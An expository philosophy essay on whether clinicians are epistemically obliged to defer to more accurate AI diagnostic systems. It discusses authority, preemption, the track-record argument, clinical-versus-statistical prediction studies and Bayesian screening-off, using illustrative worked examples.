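# Is there a duty to defer to accurate AI predictions? Epistemic obligation, understanding and trust

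## The question and its terms

Epistemic deference to AI means adopting the verdict of an artificial intelligence system because the system gave it. Philosophers and medical ethicists disagree about whether anyone is ever obliged to do this, and most of them argue from medical diagnosis. A typical case runs as follows. A clinician examines a scan of a patient's lung and judges that the nodule in it is benign. A diagnostic system analyses the same scan and returns the verdict "malignant". The clinician knows how both of them have done in the past. On 1,000 earlier scans of this kind, for which biopsy or long follow-up later settled the diagnosis, the system was right 930 times and the clinician 860 times. (The figures are invented, for illustration.)

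The disputed claim is that the clinician, knowing of the AI's better record, is obliged to give up "benign" and adopt "malignant". This obligation is meant to be epistemic, meaning that it comes from the aim of getting the diagnosis right and would exist even if no law, hospital rule or duty to the patient required it. Its defenders also call it *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it.

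### Four things the duty could demand

"Adopt the system's verdict" can mean several things. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch variously describe medical practitioners' duty as relying on a superior system, aligning one's verdict with it, following it, and acting in accordance with its recommendations. A clinician could do some of these without the others.

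At its weakest, the duty would require only that a clinician consult the system, by running the scan through it and looking at the result before settling on a diagnosis. A clinician who does this, reconsiders and still concludes "benign" has met that requirement.

A duty to believe the output requires more, since the clinician must come to think that the nodule is malignant. Belief comes in degrees, so if the system reports an 80% probability of malignancy, believing its output would mean the clinician becomes about 80% confident that the nodule is malignant.

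Most people can't change a belief just by deciding to, but they can decide what to take as given. The clinician might therefore use the output "malignant" as a premise when she works out the next steps at a planning meeting, even if she still has private doubts about the image.

A clinician can also act on the output, by ordering a biopsy or removing the nodule. Whether she does so depends on more than what she believes. A clinician who puts the chance of cancer at one in ten may well order a biopsy, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Another who is convinced the patient has cancer may hold back from surgery because the patient is frail or refuses. Bjerring and Busch mention a patient's right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment as something that might override the duty. That right can excuse a clinician from acting on the system's recommendation,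 but it gives her no reason to think the recommendation is mistaken, so it doesn't affect a duty to believe.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe, and practical authority, which concerns what to do. The two often go together. In *Epistemic Authority*, the epistemologist Christoph Jäger (2022) gives the example of the head of a fire department, who can give orders because she knows more than others about fires and rescues. But a diagnostic system's reading of the scan can bear on what the clinician ought to believe even if the system has no power to give orders.

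### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

*Accuracy* is how often a system's outputs are correct on a stated set of cases. In the example, accuracy on the 1,000 scans is 93% for the system and 86% for the clinician. These figures apply only to those scans, and the same software might do worse on images from a different machine.

*Reliability* is a tendency to produce correct outputs across the conditions in which people actually use a system. In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) says that a source reliably exercises an ability if it does so often enough, in suitable circumstances, and over a sufficiently large and varied run of uses. He does not fix a threshold, but suggests that the rate should be above 50%, and in many situations considerably higher, particularly where someone's life depends on the answer. If all 1,000 scans came from one hospital with one type of scanner, they would establish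 the system's accuracy there but not its reliability elsewhere.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the scans to which it gives an 80% probability of malignancy turn out to be malignant. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. A system that always reports 99% confidence and is right 93% of the time is accurate but overconfident. For a clinician deciding whether to order a biopsy, calibration may matter more than which of two labels the system chooses, because she needs to know how likely cancer is.

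### Deference and authority

*Deference* is adopting a source's verdict because the source gave it. Suppose the output "malignant" prompts the clinician to look at the image again, and she changes her diagnosis because she notices an irregular edge she had missed. The system has helped her, but she has not deferred to it. She defers if she changes her diagnosis because the system returned "malignant".

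An *epistemic authority* is, roughly, a source that is much better placed than a given person to find out the truth about something, and that can help that person find it out. Jäger (2022) defines the term more exactly. A source is a recognised epistemic authority for a person if it is able and prepared to help them reach their epistemic goals in some domain, if it can do so because it is in a substantially better position in that domain, and if the person correctly believes all this. Epistemic goals include having true beliefs, gaining knowledge and coming to understand a subject.

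Authority in this sense is always relative to a person, a domain and a goal. The system may be an authority for this clinician but not for a chest radiologist who gets 95% of such scans right. A system with an excellent record on lung nodules isn't an authority on whether the patient could survive an operation. It may be the clinician's best source if she wants a correct diagnosis, but if she wants to understand why this nodule is cancerous, the word "malignant" alone is of little use, and an experienced colleague with a slightly worse record could be the better authority. Jäger also makes authority relative to a time, since a source can lose its advantage, for instance when a hospital replaces its scanners.

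The person's belief must also be true. If a clinician wrongly believes that the system is superior to her, it is what Jäger calls a false authority. A superior system is not yet a recognised authority for her if she has never seen its record, so the disputed claim begins from what the clinician knows.

Jäger gives two examples of gaps that are normally too small to make a source "substantially" better. He says that we would not normally treat a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, and in the later article he says the same of 90% against 87%. He adds there that a fairly small gap may count when the stakes are high. Real gaps can be this small. Bjerring and Busch cite a system for referring patients with retinal disease that had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. The gap is little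 more than one percentage point, smaller than in either of Jäger's examples, but it means the system made nearly a fifth fewer errors than the specialists, and the errors concern people's sight. Whether such a system is an authority for the specialists depends on how one measures the gap and how serious a mistake would be. The lung scan case is easier, because the system makes half as many errors as the clinician.

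The word "prepared" in the definition also causes some trouble, since it is doubtful that software can be prepared to help anyone. Jäger's later definition drops the word and requires instead that the source have the capacity to help and reliably exercise it. He added the requirement of reliable exercise because some human experts know the truth but deceive their clients. He chose the word "source" to include AI systems, but he leaves open whether any authority they have derives from human authority.

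An authority does not have to be an *expert*; parents with an ordinary education can be authorities on algebra for a young child. An expert meets a high standard of competence in a domain, regardless of how much the person asking knows. Philosophers disagree about whether that standard includes understanding, and whether a diagnostic system could ever meet it depends on the answer.

*Preemption* is the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Suppose the clinician thinks the nodule is benign because it has not grown in three years. On Jäger's analysis of preemption, she should adopt the authority's verdict, and she should also let the fact that the authority holds it replace her own reasons. She need not forget that the nodule has not grown, but her belief should no longer rest on that. Even if the system had also returned "benign", she would have to base her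 belief on its verdict and not on the lack of growth. On the rival *total evidence view*, she should weigh the output together with the nodule's history and everything else she knows.

### Opacity and understanding

A system is *opaque*, or a "black box", when its users, and often its makers, cannot follow why it gave one output and not another. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, attributes this opacity to computational processes too fast and complex for humans to grasp fully how they reach their results. In the scan case, the clinician can see the image that goes in and the word that comes out, but nobody can tell her how the system got from one to the other.

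Bjerring and Busch explain how this comes about in deep learning, a common technique for analysing images. A deep learning network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed mathematical function and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct ones. Anyone with some mathematics can follow what a single unit does, but the behaviour of the whole network depends on the values of what may be millions of weights, and no programmer chose those values to express a medical principle. The designers of older "expert systems" interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as explicit if-then rules, so a user could in principle explain an output by retracing the rules that produced it.

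*Understanding* means grasping why something is so, beyond knowing that it is so. Jäger describes it as grasping systematic connections among the elements of a complex whole. The clinician can know from a pathologist that the nodule is malignant. She understands why if she can connect its irregular edge with how tumours grow into the surrounding tissue, and can say what she would have expected to see if it were a harmless scar. An opaque system with a good record might give her the knowledge without the understanding, and a good part of the dispute is about how much that matters.

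### Where the debate comes from

The debate about deferring to machines follows an older one about deferring to people. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, describes a continuing dispute over whether experts' opinions bind the rest of us and whether we have a duty to believe what they tell us. The classical theory, which Linda Zagzebski published in 2012, applies Joseph Raz's idea of preemption to belief. Raz had used the idea to explain political authority. On his account, a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own reasons about what to do.

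Another source is research comparing statistical formulas with expert judgement, which goes back to the first half of the twentieth century. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, Bishop and Trout (2002) complained that philosophers of science had neglected this research. They took its straightforward lesson to be that, for a very wide range of prediction problems, statistical prediction rules are at least as reliable as human experts and typically more so. A simple rule of this kind adds up a few pieces of information with fixed weights, and a clinician could check the sum on paper.

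She could not do that with a deep learning network. Medical ethicists took up the question in this new form from about 2019, as studies began to report networks that matched specialists at reading medical images. They worried partly about patients, who might receive a diagnosis that no one treating them could explain.

### The positions

Bjerring and Busch hold that practitioners have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with a system that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are. AI preemptionism goes further and holds that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange (2025) formulates this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* in order to reject it. He defends a total evidence view, on which the output is one reason to weigh alongside others, and the user should defer by default but not when there are specific grounds for doubt.

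Computational reliabilism is the view that a person can justifiably believe the results of an opaque system if recognised indicators, such as successful tests, show that it is reliable. Some philosophers object that people who make decisions for others need to understand the grounds of those decisions, however good the predictions are. Other critics question whether a system's record over many medical scans settles what to believe about a particular scan.

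Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert because, they argue, expertise requires understanding. They claim that a person and a system can become so integrated that the pair counts as the knower, and that this "hybrid" agent is what we should trust and what any duty to defer would require us to defer to. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau (2026), who attacks the analogy between AI and human experts. They say the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

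## The case that greater accuracy creates a duty to defer

### From the imaging expert to the machine

Bjerring and Busch start from an ordinary referral. A general practitioner is unsure how to interpret an MR image. He should adopt the opinion that an expert in MR imaging would form after inspecting it, partly because the expert knows more about the field, diagnoses more reliably and makes more accurate predictions from such images. Now suppose that an AI system outperforms the expert in every respect in which the expert outperforms the general practitioner. The system then plays the expert's role, and the expert should align her verdict with the system's. Written out, the argument has four steps:

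1. The general practitioner should adopt the expert's reading of the image.
2. He should do so because the expert is more knowledgeable, more reliable and more accurate than he is.
3. An AI system can surpass the expert in all these respects.
4. So the expert should, other things being equal, adopt the system's reading.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Bjerring and Busch say only that the expert's superiority is part of the reason for adopting her view. If the rest of the reason is that she can answer the general practitioner's questions, or that she will take responsibility for a mistake, a system could be more accurate than she is without anyone having the same obligation to believe it. In another of their examples, a practitioner uses a new method of blood testing that he knows to be more reliable than the older ones, though he doesn't really understand how it works or why it is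 better. They take it as clear that he has an epistemic obligation to rely on it. A blood test can't answer questions or take responsibility, so in this case known reliability seems to be enough.

The argument mostly concerns future systems. Bjerring and Busch grant that, when they were writing, researchers struggled to reproduce machine-learning results and had no standard measures for comparing systems with practitioners, and that developers did not have to publish the situations in which their systems failed. They call these problems "childhood diseases" and assume that they have been solved. They also assume that the system has more information than an expert practitioner. This is a large assumption, because in the study of retinal disease that they cite, the differences between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians could use patient histories and clinical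 notes along with the scan. A reviewer of their paper suggested that the strength of the duty might therefore vary with what a clinician knows, so that a junior doctor with little information would have more reason to take an output at face value than an experienced colleague.

The duty is also only prima facie, so other considerations can override it. Bjerring and Busch recognise a patient's right to withdraw from AI-assisted care, and they allow a practitioner and patient to look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with the patient's values. They also mention practical know-how, a part of medical judgement that some writers think nobody could encode in software, as a possible excuse for departing from a system's advice. A patient's rights and values bear on how the practitioner acts, but know-how matters to a diagnosis only if it helps the practitioner get some cases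 right that the system gets wrong. In those cases the system isn't superior to her, so there is no duty for know-how to override.

Bjerring and Busch treat an AI system as a decision aid that practitioners need not follow in every case. They set out the duty to defer mainly to show that it conflicts with the ideals of patient-centred medicine.

### The track-record argument

Unlike the general practitioner in the referral example, the clinician who thinks the lung nodule is benign has her own reading and reasons for it. She may wonder why she can't give a lot of weight to the system's verdict and some to her own. The track-record argument is meant to show that this compromise would make her less accurate.

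Joseph Raz first made the argument using the example of a decision about whether to sell some shares, and Keren explains it in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. An investor has advice from a financial expert, and all he knows about her is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. If he treats her advice as one consideration among others, it will change his mind in only some of the cases where they disagree. He will then make mistakes at her rate when he follows her and at his own higher rate when he overrides her. His overall record will be better than it was but still worse than hers. He can match her record only by letting her judgement replace his every time.

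Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the same reasoning to belief. On her account, I am justified in treating someone's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what they believe than by trying to work the matter out myself. She says even inanimate objects such as GPS systems can be authoritative in this way, though she thinks the authority of persons is stronger because it involves trust between them.

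Lange states the argument for deferring to AI, though he rejects its conclusion. The argument is that if a system reliably outperforms its user, she is most likely to reach a correct view by replacing her own reasons with the system's verdict, and that any "half-measure" risks lowering her accuracy, which would be epistemically irresponsible. He adds that the argument is more attractive for machines than for people, because some systems in narrow domains do not get tired and lack human cognitive biases. They can also improve faster than a person who needs years to build expertise, and they have no career or income to protect.

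Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that deferring is the more accurate policy. Keren goes further and calls it a duty. He says we may accept a trustworthy layperson's word without checking it against everything else we know, though we may also check it. With an epistemic authority, he thinks it would be epistemically irresponsible to form a belief by weighing the evidence ourselves, so the authority has the power to create a duty to believe. As evidence, he says that we blame laypeople who refuse to defer to scientists, and that we can't consistently tell someone to believe something on a scientist's authority and then complain that she didn't weigh all the evidence. Zagzebski avoids the word "duty" because of her views about duty in general, and prefers to say what a rational person "should" do, but she doesn't regard the difference as serious.

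Keren also shows that being more accurate than the user can't be enough by itself. In his example, Al knows that he will probably get a certain question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is also very likely to get it wrong, but slightly less likely than he is. Deferring to Sue is the best Al can do, but it doesn't justify his belief. If someone asked him how he knew the answer, it wouldn't be enough to say that his other methods were even worse. Similarly, a diagnostic system must be reliable as well as more accurate than the clinician. Bjerring and Busch's imagined system would easily meet both conditions, but a system that was right about a rare cancer 30% of the time wouldn't be reliable enough, even if doctors were right only 20% of the time.

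### What happens when the two disagree

A small calculation shows how strong the track-record argument is and where it leaves room for exceptions. Suppose that a system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a clinician in 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a case the clinician gets wrong is no more likely than any other to be one the system gets wrong. The expected results are:

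| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The clinician and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them, or 69%. If the clinician always defers, she gets 90 cases right. If she instead adopts a version of Raz's compromise and tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to get 85 right, made up of the 72 on which both are right and half of the 26. Each override chosen at random lowers her expected number of correct answers by about 0.38.

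On yes-or-no questions, the more accurate of two sources is always right in most of their disagreements, whether or not their errors are independent. The system gets 10 more cases right than the clinician, and the cases that both get right count equally towards each total. So the cases that only the system gets right must outnumber those that only the clinician gets right by 10. If the clinician gets wrong every case that the system gets wrong, they disagree in 10 cases and the system is right in all of them. If they never get the same case wrong, they disagree in 30 and the system is right in 20.

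But the clinician doesn't have to choose at random. With independent errors, the system is wrong in 8 of the 26 disagreements, and if she could tell which 8, she would get 98 cases right. Even if she overrides the system 10 times and is right in 6 of them, she gets 92 right. If she is right in only 4, she gets 88 and would have done better to defer. Overriding helps only if she can pick out cases in which the system is more likely to be wrong than right.

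Knowing when to override the system is hard, because the odds in a disagreement start at 18 to 8 in its favour. A warning sign, such as an unusual patient history, justifies an override only if it is more than 2.25 times as common among disagreements where the system is wrong as among those where it is right. A feature that is equally common in both groups doesn't change the odds, however important it seems to her.

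Her own judgement should still affect how confident she is in the system's verdict, even if it should never lead her to reverse it. Without an opinion of her own, she could be 90% confident in the verdict. When she has independently reached the opposite one, the system is right only 69% of the time, and when she has independently reached the same one, it is right in 72 cases out of 74.

Keren objects to Raz's argument on the grounds that an investor must either sell or keep his shares, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the clinician suspends judgement in all 26 disagreements, she ends up with 72 true beliefs and 2 false ones, compared with 90 and 10 if she always defers. She gives up 18 true beliefs to avoid 8 false ones, which is worthwhile if and only if a false belief is more than 2.25 times as bad as a true belief is good.

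Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, so the best policy is to believe when the authority believes and suspend judgement when the authority does. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than about gaining truth could reasonably suspend judgement more often. Her main reply doesn't quite meet the objection, because the authority may not know that the clinician disagrees, and that disagreement lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 69%. The track-record argument therefore supports siding with the system if the clinician must give one answer or the other. It gives weaker support to the claim that she should be as confident as if she had never looked at the scan.

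### Statistical formulas against clinicians

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes the earliest comparison of mechanical and human predictions they knew of, a 1928 study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each offender, Burgess simply counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everybody.

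Sarbin's 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation. The counsellors used aptitude tests, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about each student's home and hobbies, and an interview. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record, but it did about as well as the counsellors for female students and significantly better for male students.

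The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but the researchers had inflated their statistics and it should have counted as a draw. In all the others, the statistical method did at least as well as clinical judgement. The book caused a good deal of anxiety among clinicians and prompted many more comparisons.

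In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians with mechanical methods of prediction, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

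If anything, the clinicians had an advantage in the comparison, because in most of the studies they had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The 8 studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, so they don't show that human judgement is superior in any particular field. Years of training and experience made little or no difference.

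The formulas were often very simple. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that "proper" linear models, which are weighted sums of the predictors with weights chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, outperform clinical intuition at predicting one number, such as a graduate student's grade average, from others. "Improper" models use weights that are not optimal, but Grove and Meehl note that equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well, though properly weighted formulas did best in their own collection of studies. This suggests that a formula gains much of its advantage by combining the same facts in the same way each time.

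Bishop and Trout conclude that people who have a more reliable rule available for a prediction ought to use it. Grove and Meehl accuse many clinicians of unethical behaviour for relying on informal judgement when their decisions have grave consequences for other people. They dismiss the suggestion that a professional should "use both" methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant named Jones will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. This reply works well for admissions but less well for belief, because a committee member can become less sure about Jones without settling on either prediction.

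Grove and Meehl think it fair to count the 64 studies that showed roughly equal accuracy in favour of the formula, because formulas usually cost less. A hospital may have good reason to save money, but the saving gives a clinician no reason to think that the formula is right about her patient. Only the studies in which the formula was clearly more accurate directly support an epistemic duty. Most of the formulas in this research were also much simpler than a deep learning network, so the research can't establish that any particular AI system is better than the people who use it. It does support the more limited claim that professionals with rich information and long experience often predict less accurately than a mechanical rule, and that they can't assume they are exceptions.

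### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the standard exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Keeping the 90% estimate would be absurd, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs and we know without a study that someone who has just broken a leg will probably stay home.

Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any fact of this kind that a formula leaves out. In the lung scan case, the clinician might discover that the scan is mislabelled and belongs to another patient. She should then ignore the verdict "malignant", however good the system's record is. A defender of the duty can accept this, because the record is based on correctly labelled scans and doesn't show how often the system is right about a patient whose scan it has never analysed. Bjerring and Busch assume that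 the system has all the relevant evidence, which would rule out most such cases because that evidence would include the broken leg. Real systems don't have all the relevant evidence, so the exception matters a good deal in practice.

But people see broken-leg exceptions more often than they occur. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described studies in which clinicians could see a formula's output and overrule it. In one of these, by Leli and Filskov, clinicians diagnosed brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The formula alone was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without it and 75% with it, while inexperienced ones went from 63% to 68%. Both groups did better when they saw the output, but they would have done better still by copying it. They would have scored above 83% if they had overruled it only for real broken legs.

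Every patient has something unusual about them, so a clinician who disagrees with an output and looks for a reason to distrust it will usually find one. A broken leg is a convincing reason to override the formula because the fact is certain, the formula omits it, and its effect is large and obvious. The observation that a patient seems healthier than most people with cancer may have none of these features. The system may already have taken the relevant signs into account, and many patients who do have cancer also seem healthy.

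A clinician can check whether her exceptions to a system's predictions are justified by keeping a record of them. Grove and Meehl point out that testing a formula in a clinic takes little more than having someone tally the hits and misses, a job they would give to a trainee or a supervised clerk. Her overrides could be tallied the same way. If she was right in fewer than half of the yes-or-no cases in which she overruled the system, she should overrule it less often.

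### Can anyone have a duty to believe?

One objection to the whole argument is that we can't choose what we believe. We normally have a duty to do something only if we can do it. If the image still looks plainly benign to the clinician, it seems pointless to tell her she is obliged to think otherwise.

Defenders can reply that she controls many things that affect her beliefs. She can choose to look up the system's record, study the cases in which she and the system disagreed, and find out how often she was wrong. Once she sees that she was wrong in 18 of 26 disagreements, her confidence in "benign" may well drop without any effort of will. She also chooses which verdict to enter in her report. Bjerring and Busch mostly speak of relying on a system and aligning one's verdicts with it, and a person can do both deliberately. But a duty to study a track record or to write "malignant" in a report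 is a duty to act, and someone might fulfil it while privately believing that the nodule is benign.

Another reply is that duties about belief don't require voluntary control. We call a gambler irrational for believing that his luck must turn, and we don't withdraw the criticism when he says he can't help it. We expect his beliefs to respond to evidence, which they can do without his choosing them. Keren's examples of people who refuse to defer to scientists fit this pattern. On this reading, the clinician's obligation resembles a standard that her belief meets or fails to meet. Anyone who thinks that "duty" implies blame may prefer Zagzebski's "should", and that change barely weakens the argument from accuracy.

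The objection has more force against preemption, which restricts what the clinician may base her belief on as well as what she may believe. The philosopher Trent Dougherty doubts that anyone can preempt, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology "deserves close investigation". The clinician knows that the nodule hasn't grown in three years. She may be able to leave this out of a written argument, but it isn't clear that she can stop it from affecting her confidence. If she can't, she could still satisfy a duty to adopt the system's verdict, but perhaps not a duty to base her belief on that verdict alone.

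### Better than the clinician, or better than the clinician with help?

The track-record argument compares the system with the clinician working alone. It doesn't show that the system is more accurate than a clinician who can use its output. In the worked example, the clinician scores 80 alone and the system scores 90, but she might score 92 or 95 if she sees the output and overrides it wisely. A duty to adopt the system's prediction every time would then require her to be wrong more often than she needs to be. Raz's argument avoids this problem only because his investor knows nothing about the expert except that she is usually right more often than he is.

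The objection is logically correct, and defenders of the duty have to accept that the comparison should include the assisted clinician. But they can dispute how often she would beat the system. To do so she must meet the condition on overrides, which the clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study did not, and she can't just assume that she is better at this than they were. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which only one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be one of those few, without any record of her own predictions, shows what they call "considerable professional narcissism". So a clinician who has never checked her overrides has good reason to defer by default. If she checks them and finds that they are usually right, she has good reason to continue making them.

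A clinician's knowledge can also be used without leaving the final verdict to her. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Several of its 30 items were the psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, some of them highly interpretive. Wittman combined the items using fixed weights. The scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The psychiatrists' impressions were useful, but the psychiatrists were much worse than the scale at combining them. If a diagnostic system could take the clinician's impression of the nodule as an input in the same way, the combined procedure might be more accurate than either the clinician or the original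 system, and the argument from accuracy would then imply that she should defer to it.

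## The case for weighing an AI's output with other evidence

Wittman's scale had items for the psychiatrists' own impressions, but a system that analyses only a lung scan doesn't take account of what the clinician knows from other sources. She has to decide what to do with that knowledge. Preemptionists think she should set it aside once a superior system has produced its output, while on Lange's total evidence view she should combine the two.

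In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann contrasts his preemptionism about human experts with the view of philosophers such as Jennifer Lackey, who treat experts as heavyweight sources. On Lackey's view, an expert's judgement counts for a lot, but a layperson's own reasons also count and may occasionally outweigh it.

### Three objections to AI preemption

Lange takes three objections from the debate about people and argues that each is more serious when the authority is an opaque machine.

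Authorities don't know everything, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has missed. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed him, though the instructor had probably never considered his calculations, which may well have been sound. Lange thinks this problem gets worse with AI. A system with an excellent record can look infallible, and its users may assume that its output takes account of whatever they know. They would notice a human expert's limits more easily. This risk is a good reason to warn users, but it counts against preemption only if preemptionists tell users to make that assumption.

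Lackey objects that people whose thinking was shaped by an irrational community, such as a white supremacist one, will choose their authorities by that community's standards. If they then set their own reasons aside, they have little left to correct a false belief with. Lange argues that AI can entrench people less visibly, by shaping what they see and believe. He adds that AI systems don't show the signs that make us doubt a person, such as hesitation or an obvious slip in reasoning.

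Jäger replies to Lackey that a racist leader is not an authority if an authority must actually be in a better position to know, although people will still pick the wrong authorities in practice. AI preemptionists can say the same, because Lange's definition covers only systems that users correctly recognise as superior. The missing warning signs also matter more for some systems than for others. If a calibrated diagnostic system reports a 55% probability of cancer, the figure signals doubt much as a colleague's hesitation would, and biopsies will reveal the system's mistakes. Someone who gets all her news through a recommendation algorithm has no comparable check.

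The remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up good grounds for their beliefs. Jäger raises it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), especially for cases where the layperson and the authority already agree. If the clinician and the system both conclude that the nodule is benign, she must still give up the lack of growth as a ground for her belief, which Jäger regards as a step backwards. According to Lange, she loses even more if the system is opaque. A human expert who gives no reasons still shares a way of thinking with other doctors, so they can partly reconstruct the expert's reasoning. A doctor who defers to a black box gives up her own medical reasoning and may receive only a one-word output, such as "benign".

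She may lose understanding in this way without losing accuracy. She loses accuracy as well if her own reasons still add support once she has seen the output. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger sets out, thinks such reasons often do. Let *a* be the fact that an authority believes *p*, and let *r* be another reason to believe *p*. Dormandy argues that P(*p* | *a*, *r*) > P(*p* | *a*), meaning that *p* is more probable given both reasons than given the authority's belief alone. Preemptionists reply that the authority has probably taken *r* into account already, so adding it again counts it twice. Probability theory shows when each side is right.

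### When the output screens off other evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that the nodule is malignant and E the clinician's evidence that it has not grown in three years. She knows this from earlier scans, which the system never received. The system reports an 80% probability of malignancy. If it is calibrated, P(H | output), the probability of H given this output, is 0.8. She should defer to it completely if

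P(H | output, E) = P(H | output).

When this equation holds, the output *screens off* E: once she knows the output, E makes no further difference to the probability of H.

A system can be calibrated without meeting this condition. Suppose that 1,000 patients have received an output of 80% and that their nodules divide as follows (the figures are invented):

| | No growth | Growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
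| Malignant | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Benign | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The system is perfectly calibrated here, since 800 of the 1,000 nodules are malignant. But only 80 of the 200 nodules that have not grown are malignant, so the clinician should put the probability for her patient at 40%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. To take account of E, she multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how common E is among malignant nodules with this output, divided by how common it is among benign ones. Lack of growth occurs in 10% of the malignant nodules and 60% of the benign ones, so it favours "benign" by 6 to 1:

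4/1 × 1/6 = 4/6, or a probability of 40%.

If she accepts "malignant" for all 1,000 patients, she is right in 800 cases. Reversing the verdict for the 200 whose nodules have not grown would raise that to 840.

Suppose the system received the earlier scans and made proper use of them. It could return 80% for a nodule that has not grown only if the rest of the image pointed very strongly to cancer. Without the information about growth, the odds would have been 24 to 1, or 96%, and the lack of growth has already brought them down to 4 to 1, or 80%. The output now screens off E, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the clinician should stay at 80%. If she divides the odds by six again, she counts the same evidence twice and ends up at 40%.

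A system may also partly account for evidence it never received. Nodules that don't grow may tend to have smoother edges, so a system without the earlier scans might still pick up some of what they would have shown. Among patients with an output of 80%, lack of growth might then be only twice as common in benign nodules as in malignant ones. For a nodule that hasn't grown, the odds of malignancy would be 4 to 2, or a probability of 67%. So even with a complete list of the system's inputs, the clinician can't tell exactly how much weight her evidence deserves.

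Dormandy's inequality therefore holds if the authority has not fully used *r*, and fails if it has. Jäger defends her conclusion by pointing out that "the authority believes *p* partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself, and he sees no obstacle to combining them. But this difference doesn't show that *r* adds any support. Someone who knows the total of a restaurant bill learns nothing more about the total from the price of the soup, though the price becomes useful if the total turns out to be a misprint. Similarly, a clinician who keeps her own reasons in mind can still use them if the system proves faulty.

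### Formal models of deference

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. A "database expert" has more information, while an "analyst expert" is better at judging what the information supports. If a system has all of a clinician's evidence and more, and assesses it well, she can adopt its probability. If it is only the better analyst, she should adopt the probability it would give after taking her evidence into account.

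Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an advisor a "guru" if one defers completely to the way she responds to evidence. Roughly, one should believe what one expects the guru would believe if she also had one's extra evidence. The 40% in the example is an answer of this sort. Such an answer can be easier to get from software than from a person, because a user can sometimes enter the missing fact and run the system again, as Lange suggests. If there is nowhere to enter it, the clinician has to estimate what the system would have returned. She may do this badly, since she defers to the system precisely because it analyses the evidence better than she does.

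*Deference Done Better* (Dorst et al., 2021) considers experts who are not certain that they deserve deference. Someone who is certain that such an expert deserves it can't copy all of the expert's opinions, because the expert doesn't share that certainty. The paper therefore defines deferring to an expert as preferring, for any decision, to use the expert's opinions instead of one's own. It proves that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own.

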